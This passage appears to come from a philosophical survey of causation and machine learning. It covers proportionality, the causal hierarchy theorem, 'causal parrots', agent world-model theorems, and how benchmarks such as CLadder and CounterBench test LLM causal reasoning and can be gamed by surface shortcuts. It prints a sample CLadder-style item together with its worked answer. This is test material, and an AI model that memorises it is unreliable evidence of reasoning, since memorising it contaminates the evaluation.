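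Yablo denied that the scarlet colour caused Sophie to peck. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober object that this is too strict. If setting X to either 3 or 22 would make Y equal 6, it can still be true that X's being 3 made Y equal 6. Woodward agrees, and treats proportionality as a matter of degree that makes a causal claim better or worse, not true or false. He knew of only one set of experiments on whether people's judgements follow proportionality, by Yunnwen Lien and Cheng, which found that they did.

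Proportionality might be a feature of conversation instead of causation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* argues that a listener who hears that Sophie pecked because the target was crimson infers that other colours would not have made her peck, because otherwise the speaker would have named a broader cause. The claim about crimson is true, but it misleads the listener.

In *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, Hitchcock questions whether a cause has to be described at the right level. Suppose a hook that holds up to 20 pounds gives way under a picture weighing 32. Proportionality seems to favour saying that the picture fell because it weighed more than 20 pounds. But we could give its exact weight and separately state the rule that the hook fails above 20. The exact weight is also more useful, because we can use it to work out the postage and whether we can lift the picture.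 Woodward accepts this, but thinks there is still a question about how much detail to include. For example, we can explain the pressure of a gas using its temperature and volume, and ignore the position of every molecule.

In *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Kinney and Lombrozo argue that we often have good reason to leave details out of causal claims even when they make a difference. Suppose the risk of lung cancer is 1% for non-smokers, 15% for smokers of one brand and 16% for smokers of another. Proportionality favours a claim that mentions the brand. But someone who wants to avoid cancer will avoid both brands, so she loses nothing by remembering only that smoking causes cancer.

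Woodward finds this mostly plausible, but he doubts that there is one correct way to trade detail against simplicity, and he wants to know whether people do so similarly. Either answer is compatible with realism, because each brand's risk does not depend on the level of detail we prefer.

### Can human reasoning supply its own standards?

Manola and Psillos worry that Woodward assesses people's reasoning by standards he took from that same reasoning. If the standards depended entirely on human practice, they couldn't show that the practice was wrong. Woodward answers that a pattern of reasoning is justified by the goals it serves, not by the fact that people follow it. This answer works well when we can measure success without relying on people's causal judgements, for example by finding that patients recover no more often with a drug than without it. But it also assumes that people generally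 reason in ways that serve their goals, which Manola and Psillos say needs careful testing.

Andersen notes that Woodward says little about systematic errors, such as concluding that one event caused another merely because it came first. She thinks that studying what misleads people would complement his project. Illusions of causality would be an obvious place to start, because we can recognize them as errors without settling what causation is.

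Control may also not be the only purpose of causal thinking. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, observe that we don't need to know the actual cause of an event to make predictions or decide what to do. To save the bottle, someone would have to stop both Suzy and Billy, and it hardly matters whose stone would arrive first, yet people firmly distinguish the two throws. According to Manola and Psillos, Woodward suggests that we trace an outcome back to its actual cause to find something to hold responsible for it. If so, we shouldn't judge this part of causal thinking by how well it helps us control things.

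### One concept of cause or several

Hall's distinction between dependence and production raises the question of whether ordinary people also have two concepts of cause. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) summarises experiments in which Tania Lombrozo varied whether people in a story acted intentionally or by accident, and whether a biological trait had a function. When participants understood an event in terms of its function, their causal judgements depended on whether the outcome would have happened without it, not on physical connections. Lombrozo concludes that both concepts are psychologically real, whichever is the true theory of causation.

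Her results are also compatible with a single concept. Suppose Billy is escorting Suzy's bomber when he shoots down the enemy pilot. If his orders are to protect her, he would have shot down an attacker who came by another route, so the link between his presence and her success is fairly invariant. If he hit the enemy plane by accident, any small change would have broken the link. People who think of a cause as something an effect depends on, and who prefer invariant relations, would therefore give more weight to the intentional act. Woodward uses this to explain why people more readily call such acts causes when they are intentional.

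Danks and colleagues cite behavioural and brain evidence that people use different processes when they see one ball launch another and when they infer a cause from many cases. This doesn't establish that people have several concepts of causation. We can judge temperature by touch or with a thermometer, and we take both to measure the same thing. The evidence is stronger for several ways of reaching causal judgements than for several meanings of "cause".

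Even if people had several concepts of causation, it wouldn't follow that there were several causal relations in the world. A single concept could also cover relations that have little in common, as "jade" covers two different minerals.

### Differences between cultures

Many experiments on causal judgement tested university students or people recruited online, often in English. *The Cultural Fabric of Human Causal Cognition*, a review of research from several disciplines, concludes that the core of causal thinking probably has a broad evolutionary basis, but that culture shapes what people believe about causes and how they pass on those beliefs. Rose quotes the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who wrote in 1932 that if a stone fell suddenly near a Manus adult in Papua New Guinea, he would usually mutter "a spirit".

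If one person blames a spirit for a stone's fall and another blames a loose bank of earth, they disagree about the cause, but both assume there was one. Such disagreement is compatible with causal realism, since people can be wrong about causes, and it is easier to understand if there is a fact for them to disagree about.

Agreement between cultures wouldn't establish realism either. People everywhere might think alike because they have similar brains, and they can share errors for the same reason. It would be more informative to find a society that, like Hall's imaginary community, didn't distinguish causes from mere correlates, but whose members controlled their surroundings as well as anyone else. That would seriously weaken the argument from success.

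## What a learner needs in order to represent causes

Hall imagines a community that tries to prevent storms by stopping a barometer's needle from falling. A machine that learned only which things occur together could make the same mistake, and more data of the same kind might never correct it. Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this point, the causal hierarchy theorem, which describes the limits of what any learner can infer from observation alone.

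### The causal hierarchy theorem

Suppose that half of all patients take a certain drug and half of all patients recover, with no association between the two. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two situations that would produce these records: one in which the drug is useless, and another in which it would cure some patients, but those patients never take it.

| Share of patients | Take the drug? | Recover? | Would recover if given a useless drug? | Would recover if given a useful drug? |
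|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | yes | no | no | no |
| 1/4 | no | no | no | yes |
| 1/4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1/4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

If a doctor gave everyone the drug, half would recover in the first situation and three quarters in the second. So P(recovery | do(drug)) is either 0.50 or 0.75, and more records of the same kind would not show which is correct.

The general result is about structural causal models. A structural causal model is a causal graph with an equation for each variable, which fixes its value from its direct causes and some unobserved background factors, and with probabilities for those factors. Write M ∼₁ M′ when two models agree on every question about association, and M ∼₂ M′ when they agree on every question about intervention. If M* is the true model, observation settles all questions about intervention only if:

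M* ∼₁ M implies M* ∼₂ M, for every model M of the same variables

Bareinboim and colleagues showed that observations alone never determine the results of all interventions. For every causal model, another model predicts the same observations but a different result for some intervention.

Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose a randomised trial finds that half the patients recover with the drug and half without it. The drug may do nothing, or half the patients may recover only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. A patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway in the first case, but would have lived without it in the second. Experiments can settle such questions in some cases, such as a lamp that is on exactly when its switch is on, but the probability of picking such a case would be zero if someone picked a structural causal model at random.

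The theorem concerns what data establish by themselves, so it doesn't rule out learning more by adding knowledge or assumptions. If a learner knows the causal graph, she can often calculate the effect of an intervention from records, without an experiment, as in the case of the barometer. If she assumes that no independence in the data is an accident, she can often work out part of the graph.

Comparing different settings also helps a learner represent causes. Suppose one town requires doctors to give everybody a drug, and a neighbouring town lets patients choose. If the towns are otherwise alike, comparing them shows what happens when someone other than the patient decides who takes the drug. A learner who can't make such comparisons may still be able to read about a trial that someone else ran, which is a way to learn the result of an intervention through observation.

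### Causal parrots

During its initial training, a language model doesn't choose its text or change anything in the world. The hierarchy theorem therefore seems to imply that it can't learn about causes, however much it reads. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that there is a way around this, because the text already contains causal claims.

Zečević and colleagues give the example that air gets colder with altitude. Someone could infer this from temperatures at many heights, with some assumptions about how causes work, or could read it in an encyclopedia. To describe the second route, they define a meta model, a causal model in which ordinary observations are enough to answer questions about interventions in another causal model. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth increases both. If one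 of the meta model's variables is a statement of the causal graph in which wealth causes both, anyone who observes that variable can tell that making people eat more chocolate won't produce more laureates.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only when the fact was in its training data and repeating it reduced the training error. On this view, the models are "causal parrots", and they also make mistakes because their training text contains false claims as well as true ones.

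There is little evidence for the conjecture. Zečević and colleagues thought it infeasible to trace an answer to the texts that produced it, so they tested only whether models answered correctly. A model that reasoned about causes would also answer correctly. One of their results fits poorly with a strict version of the conjecture. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things with names such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and it could not have learned what a Quab causes from its training text. It may have learned from that text how to reason along a chain, but that is more than repeating facts.

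### Would people pass the same test?

Most people have never compared the lungs of smokers and non-smokers, and believe that smoking causes cancer because teachers, doctors and books told them so. If learning a causal fact from words means that a model is merely repeating it, then the same is true of most people for most causes.

Zečević and colleagues accept that people learn from the same encyclopedias as language models. They also write that a model counts as causal about a question if it has the right answer about the intervention, wherever the answer came from. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that understanding means learning from measurements, and that reading an article doesn't count.

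One argument that people understand the causal claims they read is that they can use them. Someone who reads that air is colder higher up can work out that she should take a coat up the mountain, and that cooling a town would not lift it. This is a reasonable test of whether she has understood the claim, but a machine could pass it too.

Another defence is that people may understand testimony about causes in terms of their own experience of changing things, which a model trained only on text does not have. Babies kick to make a mobile move long before anyone tells them about causes. This difference is real, but it counts against the model only if the experience gives people some ability that the model lacks.

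### Difference-making in text

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that language models do more than recombine what they have read, and that their training follows the method of difference. People use this method when they flip one switch at a time in an unfamiliar room to find out which light each one controls. For a language model, the switches are the words so far and the light is the next word.

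Suppose the training text contains four sentences like "The English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", and the model has to predict the last word of each. The sentences differ only in these places:

| "Word" or "token" | English term | Other language | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| word | dog | German | Hund |
| token | dog | German | Hund |
| word | dog | French | chien |
| word | cat | German | Katze |

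A model that ignores the difference between "German" and "French", or between "dog" and "cat", will get at least one sentence wrong. A model that treats "word" and "token" as importantly different will also make more errors. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors, so it should gradually learn which differences between words matter. Pietsch thinks this is why developers want varied text and usually delete repeated passages.

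The method needs enough variation. If the model were trained only on the first sentence and "The English token 'cat' translates to the French 'chat'", three words would change at once, and the data wouldn't show which of them mattered. Pietsch thinks networks favour simple explanations in such cases because some of their layers are too small to store every detail.

Getting from differences between words to causes in the world takes a further step. In an example from Pietsch, rain makes a street wet and people in raincoats are present in 95% of cases. A model that learns to predict wet streets should rely on the rain and ignore the raincoats, because the raincoats would sometimes mislead it. But this works only if the text mentions the rain. If it mentioned only raincoats, the best predictor would use them, as a forecaster uses a barometer.

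Prediction doesn't reveal the direction of causation either. "It rained" helps predict that the next sentence will mention a wet street, and "the street was wet" helps predict that it will mention rain. Changing either sentence changes what a good model predicts, yet wetting the street doesn't make it rain. Pietsch also acknowledges that the method doesn't distinguish causal connections from definitions, so it treats the link between "bachelor" and "unmarried" like the link between a struck match and a flame. He sees this as an advantage for modelling language, but it is a disadvantage for a learner that needs to know what would happen if it struck the match.

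Models trained on text therefore probably rely on testimony for much of their causal knowledge. Writers say that rain wets streets, describe experiments and use words such as "because". Learning which words make a difference could help a model apply these claims to cases that no writer has described.

Testimony varies in quality, however. As Pietsch shows, the usual measure of training error is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a proportion y of passages continue in a certain way and the model gives that continuation the probability x, its average error is:

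−y ln x − (1 − y) ln(1 − x)

A model trained to predict text does best when the probability it gives each continuation matches how often that continuation occurs. If 70 of 100 otherwise identical passages blame malaria on mosquitoes and 30 blame it on bad air, the best predictor gives bad air a probability of 0.3, whatever the medical evidence. Real passages differ, and a model can learn that textbooks blame mosquitoes while old letters blame bad air. But knowing what each kind of writer would say is different from having a view about malaria. Developers try to address this by training models further on answers that people or programs have checked.

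### When data from interventions help

If reports of interventions help a learner get round the hierarchy theorem, adding more of them to the training data seems natural. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested this with small networks of the kind used in language models, trained on numbers from invented worlds of 5 to 12 variables. In each test world, a hidden confounder made Y tend to be low when X was high, although raising X would raise Y. The model saw a few records from that world and then had to predict Y when X was forced to various values.

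When the records were all observations, increasing the share of training examples drawn from interventions didn't help. The models predicted larger effects, but usually in the wrong direction. Xun then drew all the training examples from interventions and varied the records that the models saw alongside each question. These were the results in 50 worlds:

| Records shown to the model | Right direction | Little or no effect | Wrong direction |
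|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The model trained on both kinds of record had learned something from the interventions, because it gave the right direction in 7 of 9 worlds when Xun removed the observations at test time. Giving it more interventions while keeping the observations didn't help. Xun suggests that the model had learned to rely on the observed correlations because they usually gave the right answer in training, where few pairs of variables had a hidden confounder.

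The 41 correct answers are less impressive because raising X raised Y in every test world, so a model that always predicted a positive effect would have been right 50 times. Xun found some evidence of this bias on a separate test that included negative effects, where the model trained on interventions gave the wrong direction in 24 of 27 negative cases. Xun then retrained the models in worlds with effects in both directions. In new worlds of the same kind, the model trained only on interventions could now infer the direction from its records, while the model trained on both kinds of record predicted almost no effect. On the separate test, the bias towards positive effects remained.

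These networks are far smaller than commercial ones and were not trained on prose. A larger version, with 0.93 billion parameters, also gave the wrong direction more often when its records included observations. The experiment suggests that data from interventions is not enough, because a learner also has to recognise when that data should outweigh a correlation.

### What success in changing surroundings implies

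Another approach is to start with a successful agent and ask what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved such a theorem about an agent's regret in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. Regret is how far the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible.

The proof relies on the idea that an agent's decisions can reveal what it expects to happen after an intervention. Suppose a captain must decide, without seeing the sky, whether to sail. She gains 1 if she sails in calm weather, loses 1 if she sails into a storm and gains nothing if she stays in port. Someone tells her that he will cause a storm with probability q, and otherwise will pin the barometer's needle at "low".

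In the earlier figures, the probability of a storm is 0.25 when someone pins the needle. A captain who knows this puts the overall probability of a storm at q + 0.25(1 − q), which reaches 0.5 when q is 1/3. She should stay in port once q is above 1/3. If we see her switch at q = 1/3, we can calculate that P(storm | do(low reading)) = 0.25.

A captain who treats the pinned needle as an ordinary low reading will use about 0.50 instead of 0.25, and will stay in port for almost any value of q. When q is 0.1, she forgoes an average gain of 0.35 by staying. To avoid such losses under every combination of interventions, an agent must respond correctly to all of them, so its decisions contain the information in the causal graph.

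Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all decision problems of a certain kind, the best decisions determine the whole causal graph of the variables that affect the payoff, along with their probabilities. If the decisions are only nearly the best, they determine an approximate model. Its error shrinks with the regret, though it may leave out weak causal links. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to work out good decisions. The main assumptions are:

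- The agent's decision affects its payoff but not the rest of the environment, as when a doctor sorts patients by risk.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent copes with interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and with random mixtures of these interventions.
- It knows which change has occurred but has no chance to retrain.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable changes how much the payoff varies but never its average.

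Richens and Everitt expect that the result would hold without the first assumption. The third is much more demanding, because no real agent copes with every possible change. They suggest that an agent that copes with fewer changes will have learned only part of the causal model.

Even though the agent in the theorem makes a single decision for a single payoff, we can infer from its choices how hidden variables affect one another, as well as what affects the payoff. This makes the theorem stronger than the nearly circular claim that an agent that responds well to every intervention must know what interventions do.

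Richens and Everitt's theorem is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem. They point out that an agent can't learn to cope with all these changes if its training data and built-in assumptions don't determine the causal graph. Their theorem therefore establishes what a successful agent must have learned, but not whether a given kind of training can produce such an agent.

### What success at many goals implies

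Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. One of their examples is a robot that must either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer. Its choice shows which plan it treats as more likely to succeed. By offering an agent many such choices, we can estimate P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to another state. The error is at most:

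√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

n is the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle, and δ is the largest proportion by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If an agent handles 51-step goals as well as possible, the estimate of a 50% probability is within 10 percentage points of the true value, and with 201 steps it is within 5. An agent that does only half as well as possible can still reveal an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

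The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can observe all of them and reach any one from any other, and that the probabilities never change. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the researchers recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly. Roughly, the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work next, and that can be the same action whether it works 30% or 90% of the time.

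The fact that language models produce one word at a time doesn't show that they lack a model of the world. The theorem shows that an agent with one-step goals doesn't need such a model, though it may have one. Predicting a word also differs from choosing an action, because a good predictor has to get the probabilities right. Many developers train models on whole tasks too, where success depends on a long series of steps.

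The model we can recover from such an agent may not be a full causal model. It describes the effects of the agent's own actions, which is a kind of causal knowledge. But if one action always lowers both the pressure and the barometer reading, the agent can use that action without knowing which of the two affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

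They also don't establish what the agent knows or whether it uses the model to plan. We could reconstruct a bus timetable from the habits of a commuter who never misses a bus, but she might have no timetable in mind, only a separate habit for each day. Similarly, an agent's choices could contain a model of the world without the agent having anything we would ordinarily call a representation of it.

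### An exchange about knowledge

In a 2024 exchange in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* about whether language models know anything about the world, the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul distinguished two kinds of knowledge. Instrumental knowledge is the ability to perform tasks by working out how they are structured. Worldly knowledge involves mental models that reflect the structure of the things they represent. Yildirim and Paul argued that language models have instrumental knowledge, and may recover some worldly knowledge to the extent that their tasks demand it.

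Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson replied that language models don't know anything. They objected that Yildirim and Paul had treated the systems as agents instead of models, and had suggested that causal understanding could come from the ability to predict alone.

The hierarchy theorem supports the objection about prediction for a system that has only passive records of the weather. It is less persuasive for a system that predicts text, because accurately predicting a report of an experiment may require information about what interventions do. The objection about agency is harder to answer. A road map contains accurate information about how to get home, but it doesn't know the way. The theorems by Richens and his co-authors don't help here, because they assume an agent with goals. They do support Yildirim and Paul's idea that more demanding tasks require more knowledge of the world,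 if having the information is enough for knowledge.

### What each view of causation would require

Whether a machine represents causes also depends on what causation is. If causes are regularities, representing them just means representing patterns of events, including what happens when people intervene. On this view, a system that only predicts text could represent causes as well as a robot could. It would still need the right patterns, such as the fact that a barometer's reading makes no difference to the chance of a storm when the air pressure is the same.

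Hume's other definition, in terms of the mind's expectations, is easier to satisfy. A language model that reads about a spark and predicts text about a flame does roughly what Hume described, if we can call its state an expectation. But it would also predict a storm after reading about a falling barometer, so on this definition it would represent many causal relations that don't exist.

Interventionists would require more. To represent X as a cause of Y, a system would have to represent that some intervention on X would change Y, and its predictions would have to differ depending on whether X changed in the ordinary way or was set from outside. It could learn this from testimony without carrying out the intervention itself. For an interventionist, acting is mainly a good way to collect evidence and correct mistakes.

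Language models can learn to collect such evidence. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, trained a small language model to choose experiments on simulated systems. At each step it proposed four interventions, such as setting a variable to 1.3. The researchers tried all four in the simulator and trained the model to prefer the most informative one. With five variables, the median error in the estimates was 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard statistical method. The model received the causal graph in advance, and a separate program stored the estimates. The model had learned which experiments were worth doing, but interventionists would look for the knowledge of causes in the whole system, not the model alone.

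Someone who believes in causal powers would say that a machine represents a cause only if it represents something in the cause that produces, or tends to produce, the effect. For example, the machine might treat a drug as keeping the same tendency in patients whose other medicines counteract it, and predict what will happen when they stop taking those medicines. But no test of behaviour would show that a machine, or a person, represents a power rather than a complicated pattern.

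Someone who believes in causal powers might also think that we get the idea of a power from exerting force. White's explanation of the launching effect, that people draw on their experience of moving things, would fit this view. If the view is right, a robot that pushed things and felt their resistance might have an idea of causation that a text predictor lacked. The predictor could still use the word "power" correctly, as people who have never seen colours can use colour words.

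The difference between acting and predicting matters most to perspectivalists such as Price, who tie causal concepts to the standpoint of someone making a decision. A system that only predicted text might describe how people use the word "cause", but it wouldn't be using the concept from its own standpoint, much as a historian can report whom each side in a war called the enemy without having an enemy herself.

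Even a language model without tools does more than predict, though. In training, the next word is already on the page, so the model is an observer. When it writes, it produces the next word itself, and that word affects what it reads and writes afterwards. Because its later words are still open while its earlier ones are fixed, it has something like a standpoint, but one about text rather than tides or medicines.

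A language agent that chooses objects to put on a blicket machine comes closer to what Price describes. It has a record of past results, its choices affect what happens next, and it can use the results to choose again. A perspectivalist could still deny that it deliberates, since a thermostat also responds to and affects its surroundings, but unlike a thermostat, the agent can compare possible actions by what each would bring about. If that is enough for deliberation, some machines already meet the perspectivalist's condition, but if deliberation also requires caring about the outcome, success at the task doesn't settle whether they do.

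## Testing whether language models reason causally

Researchers usually test a language model's causal reasoning by asking it questions. Questions about familiar subjects are a poor test, because the model may have read the answers. Researchers have therefore built formal benchmarks, in which each question states the facts the model needs and a program can calculate the answer.

### How a formal benchmark works

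One of the most widely used is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. A program chooses a causal graph, some probabilities and a question from one of Pearl's three levels, and then puts them into words. The answer is always yes or no. An item about an intervention might look like this, with invented numbers:

> Assume that only these facts hold. Zuph directly affects wibl and uvzi. Wibl directly affects uvzi. Among people without zuph, 20% of those without wibl have uvzi, and 40% of those with wibl do. Among people with zuph, the figures are 60% and 80%. Half of all people have zuph. Of those with zuph, 90% have wibl, and of those without zuph, 10% do. Would giving people wibl make uvzi more likely?

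Zuph is a confounder, so we average over it, as with air pressure in the barometer example:

P(uvzi | do(wibl)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60

P(uvzi | do(no wibl)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40

The answer is yes. Someone who ignored the confounder and compared people with and without wibl would find that 76% of the first group and 24% of the second have uvzi. This comparison greatly exaggerates the effect but also leads to a yes, so you can't tell from the answer which calculation the person did.

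Some CLadder items use nonsense words so that a model cannot rely on what it has read about the subject. Others use everyday stories, and some describe worlds that contradict common sense.

Corr2Cause, another benchmark by Jin and colleagues, tests whether models can tell which causal conclusions follow from a description of correlations. A question of this kind might describe the three lamps' records and ask whether A must be a cause of B. The answer is no, because the chain and the common cause are Markov equivalent.

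### Scores then and now

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new items and tested models of different ages on them. GPT-3.5 got 55.5% right, hardly better than guessing, and GPT-4 got 71.0%. Recent OpenAI models that reason before answering did much better. GPT-5.2 got 91.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.5% and GPT-5.5 got 94.7%.

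Scores on Corr2Cause have stayed lower, at least for small models. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, tested five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models scored between 22 and 35 out of 100 on F1, a measure that researchers prefer to accuracy when one answer is much more common than the other. They are far smaller than the leading commercial models, so we can't tell from their scores what the strongest models can do.

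### Shortcuts in CLadder

Clarke and colleagues examined what a high score on CLadder shows and found that its program leaves patterns in the items that give away many of the answers. Many questions about interventions can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. In the item above, 40% is more than 20% and the question asks whether uvzi becomes more likely, so the answer is yes. The shortcut would fail if wibl helped people without zuph and harmed a larger number of people with zuph, but CLadder's program rarely produces such numbers.

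Some questions can be answered without the numbers. One type concerns two separate causes of a common effect. The correct answer is always no if the question asks whether one cause affects the other, and always yes if it asks whether one does *not* affect the other.

To find out how well such patterns predict the answers, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. They gave it only surface features of each question, such as its length, the first, second and last probabilities, and whether it contained words like "increase". It answered 87% of the questions correctly. Training four small language models on 16,000 CLadder questions and answers raised their accuracy from between 52% and 64% to more than 94%.

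CLadder has been public since 2023 and many copies are in circulation, so developers may have included some in their training data. The researchers therefore checked what recent models do when a question lacks the information it needs:

- **Removing the graph and the background conditions** lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.
- **Removing some or all of the probabilities** lowered it further, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.
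- **Removing a single word or part of a word** sometimes reversed GPT-5.2's answer. In one question it was right every time until the researchers cut "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was almost always wrong.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that recent models most likely owe their high scores to superficial patterns learned from CLadder data.

### Do current models rely on the shortcuts?

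A high score on CLadder is weak evidence of causal reasoning, since a program that does no causal reasoning can get 87%. It is less clear whether current models get their scores the same way.

Removing the graph is a weaker test than it seems. About a quarter of the items ask only for an overall probability or a correlation, which a reader can calculate without knowing what causes what. In many others, the reader could guess the graph from the figures or the story. If the item above didn't mention the graph, the obvious guess would still lead to the right answer.

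Guessing could also explain the scores on questions with the numbers removed. A person who read an everyday story without its figures would answer from general knowledge and probably do better than chance, but that wouldn't show that she ignores the figures when she has them. General knowledge can't explain the scores on complete questions, since GPT-5.5 got 94.1% right on CLadder's items without familiar content and 95.2% on those that contradict common sense.

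A better way to detect shortcuts is to look at which questions the models get right. If a model relies on the same patterns as the forest, it should do well and badly on the same types of question. These are some of the results from Clarke and colleagues, with the three OpenAI models reasoning before they answer:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
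| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on those who had the treatment | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Two causes of a common effect | 100% | 58.6% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactuals without probabilities | 48.6% | 88.9% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

The forest did no better than chance on counterfactual questions, such as whether a room would have been dark if nobody had blown out the candle, while the language models got about nine in ten right. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol often missed the questions about common effects, although the wording alone gives the answer. A model that had learned the patterns in CLadder would surely have learned this link between wording and answer.

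GPT-5.2 also got many more questions about overall probabilities right when it reasoned before answering (99.1%) than when it answered immediately (74.9%). We would expect this if it was doing the calculation. The experiment with "hard-working" used questions of this type, so the fragile answers in it may be typical only of quick replies. None of this proves that large models reason causally, because they could still have learned subtler patterns than the forest did.

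Errors in CLadder also limit what we can learn from its scores. Dai and colleagues checked 50 items and found 8 faulty: 5 were ambiguous, 2 lacked necessary information and 1 had the wrong answer. In the item with the wrong answer, 52% of people have a trait that gives them a 58% chance of an outcome, and the rest have a 23% chance. The overall chance is 41%, but the answer key lists the outcome as more likely than not. If 16% of all items were faulty and a perfect reasoner matched the key on half of them, it would score 92%, which is about what the best models get. A sample of 50 is too small for a precise estimate, but differences between models that score above 90% probably mean little.

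### What the CounterBench scores mean

Models that had learned to reason about causes should also do well on other benchmarks. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench, a set of 1,200 counterfactual questions that use nonsense names. The correct answer is yes for half of them. OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about what guessing would give. The random forest, trained only on CLadder questions, scored 79.1%.

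The forest's score counts against the idea that the language models rely on shortcuts. It shows that some surface patterns carry over from one benchmark to the other, so the leading models should have benefited if they were using those patterns. The small models that the researchers trained on CLadder did benefit, scoring 59% to 72%. The forest's score also means that CounterBench has shortcuts of its own, so a high score on it wouldn't establish causal reasoning either.

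The language models' scores need another explanation, and one possibility is that *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "causes" in an unusual way. It builds each question from rules without any randomness. In one question, slightly reworded, Blaf causes Ziklo, either of them causes Trune, Trune causes Vork and Vork causes Lumbo. Given that Trune has occurred, would Lumbo occur without Ziklo?

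The expected answer is yes. Under the benchmark's rules, each thing happens exactly when its causes do. Trune could not have occurred without Blaf, because Ziklo depends on Blaf too. If we remove Ziklo, Blaf still brings about Trune, which brings about Vork and then Lumbo. But in ordinary English, "Trune causes Vork" doesn't mean that Trune always causes Vork or that nothing else can. Dai and colleagues therefore classify CounterBench's questions as ambiguous.

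*A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar problem with other tests. If A causes B and B causes C, the right answer to "Does A cause C?" could be yes, because A is an indirect cause, or no, because the causal graph has no arrow from A to C.

Chen and colleagues checked their answer key by having two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference answer 200 of the questions. The students agreed with the key 97.75% of the time on average, which is good evidence that the answers are right given the rules. But the students had practised on examples and discussed guidelines beforehand, so their agreement doesn't show how someone without that preparation would interpret the questions.

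Scores also depend heavily on how researchers put the questions. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, and two open models, OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, both scored 50.4%. Dai and colleagues report 58.2% and 68.3% for the same models. In the original study, GPT-4o scored 52.8% with a plain prompt and 89.4% when the prompt included worked examples and told it to work step by step. The examples may have taught it how to reason, or just what "causes" means in the benchmark. Either way, a model from 2024 could answer most of the questions, so scores near 50% for much newer models don't show that they can't.

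GPT-5.5 scored only 50.3% even when it reasoned before replying with one word. It may have interpreted every question in the same unintended way and so given nearly the same answer each time. This would produce a score of about 50%, because half the correct answers are yes and half are no. GPT-4o mini gave nearly the same answer each time on four of CounterBench's five types of question. To test whether this explains the newer models' scores, researchers could compare how often each model says yes and rerun the questions with the benchmark's rules stated in the prompt.

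### Tests that are harder to pass by recall

Another approach is to alter existing questions. *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) turns a question into a short program, changes the program, runs it to get the new answer and puts the change back into words. Some versions have different numbers or an irrelevant extra fact, and in others the model must suppose that one of the stated facts is different. Models from the GPT, Llama and Phi families did worse on the altered versions of four benchmarks, including CLadder.

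A lower score when a question's numbers are changed suggests that the model had partly memorised the original. Scores on the versions with an added supposition are harder to interpret, because those versions need an extra step and people would probably find them harder too.

Dai and colleagues wrote a program that produces 18 types of causal question and either states them formally or hides them in computer code or news-like stories. They found that 57.9% of randomly chosen questions that appear to concern interventions or counterfactuals don't require causal reasoning, for example because there is no confounder to allow for. They filtered many of these out.

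Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 66,603 of their questions raised its average score on seven other benchmarks from 58.4 to 68.1. This gain is harder to attribute to the quirks of one program, though the forest's success on CounterBench shows that some quirks carry over.

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions with no fixed answer. Its benchmark, WhatIfBench, has 220 questions collected from websites where people discuss imaginary scenarios, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.4 graded each answer in two ways. It broke the answer into claims and checked what proportion of the causal links between them the text supported, and it scored the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the supposition. The average of the two scores was 64.6 out of 100 for GPT-5.5, 59.1 for Claude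 Opus 4.7 and between 52 and 57 for the other four models.

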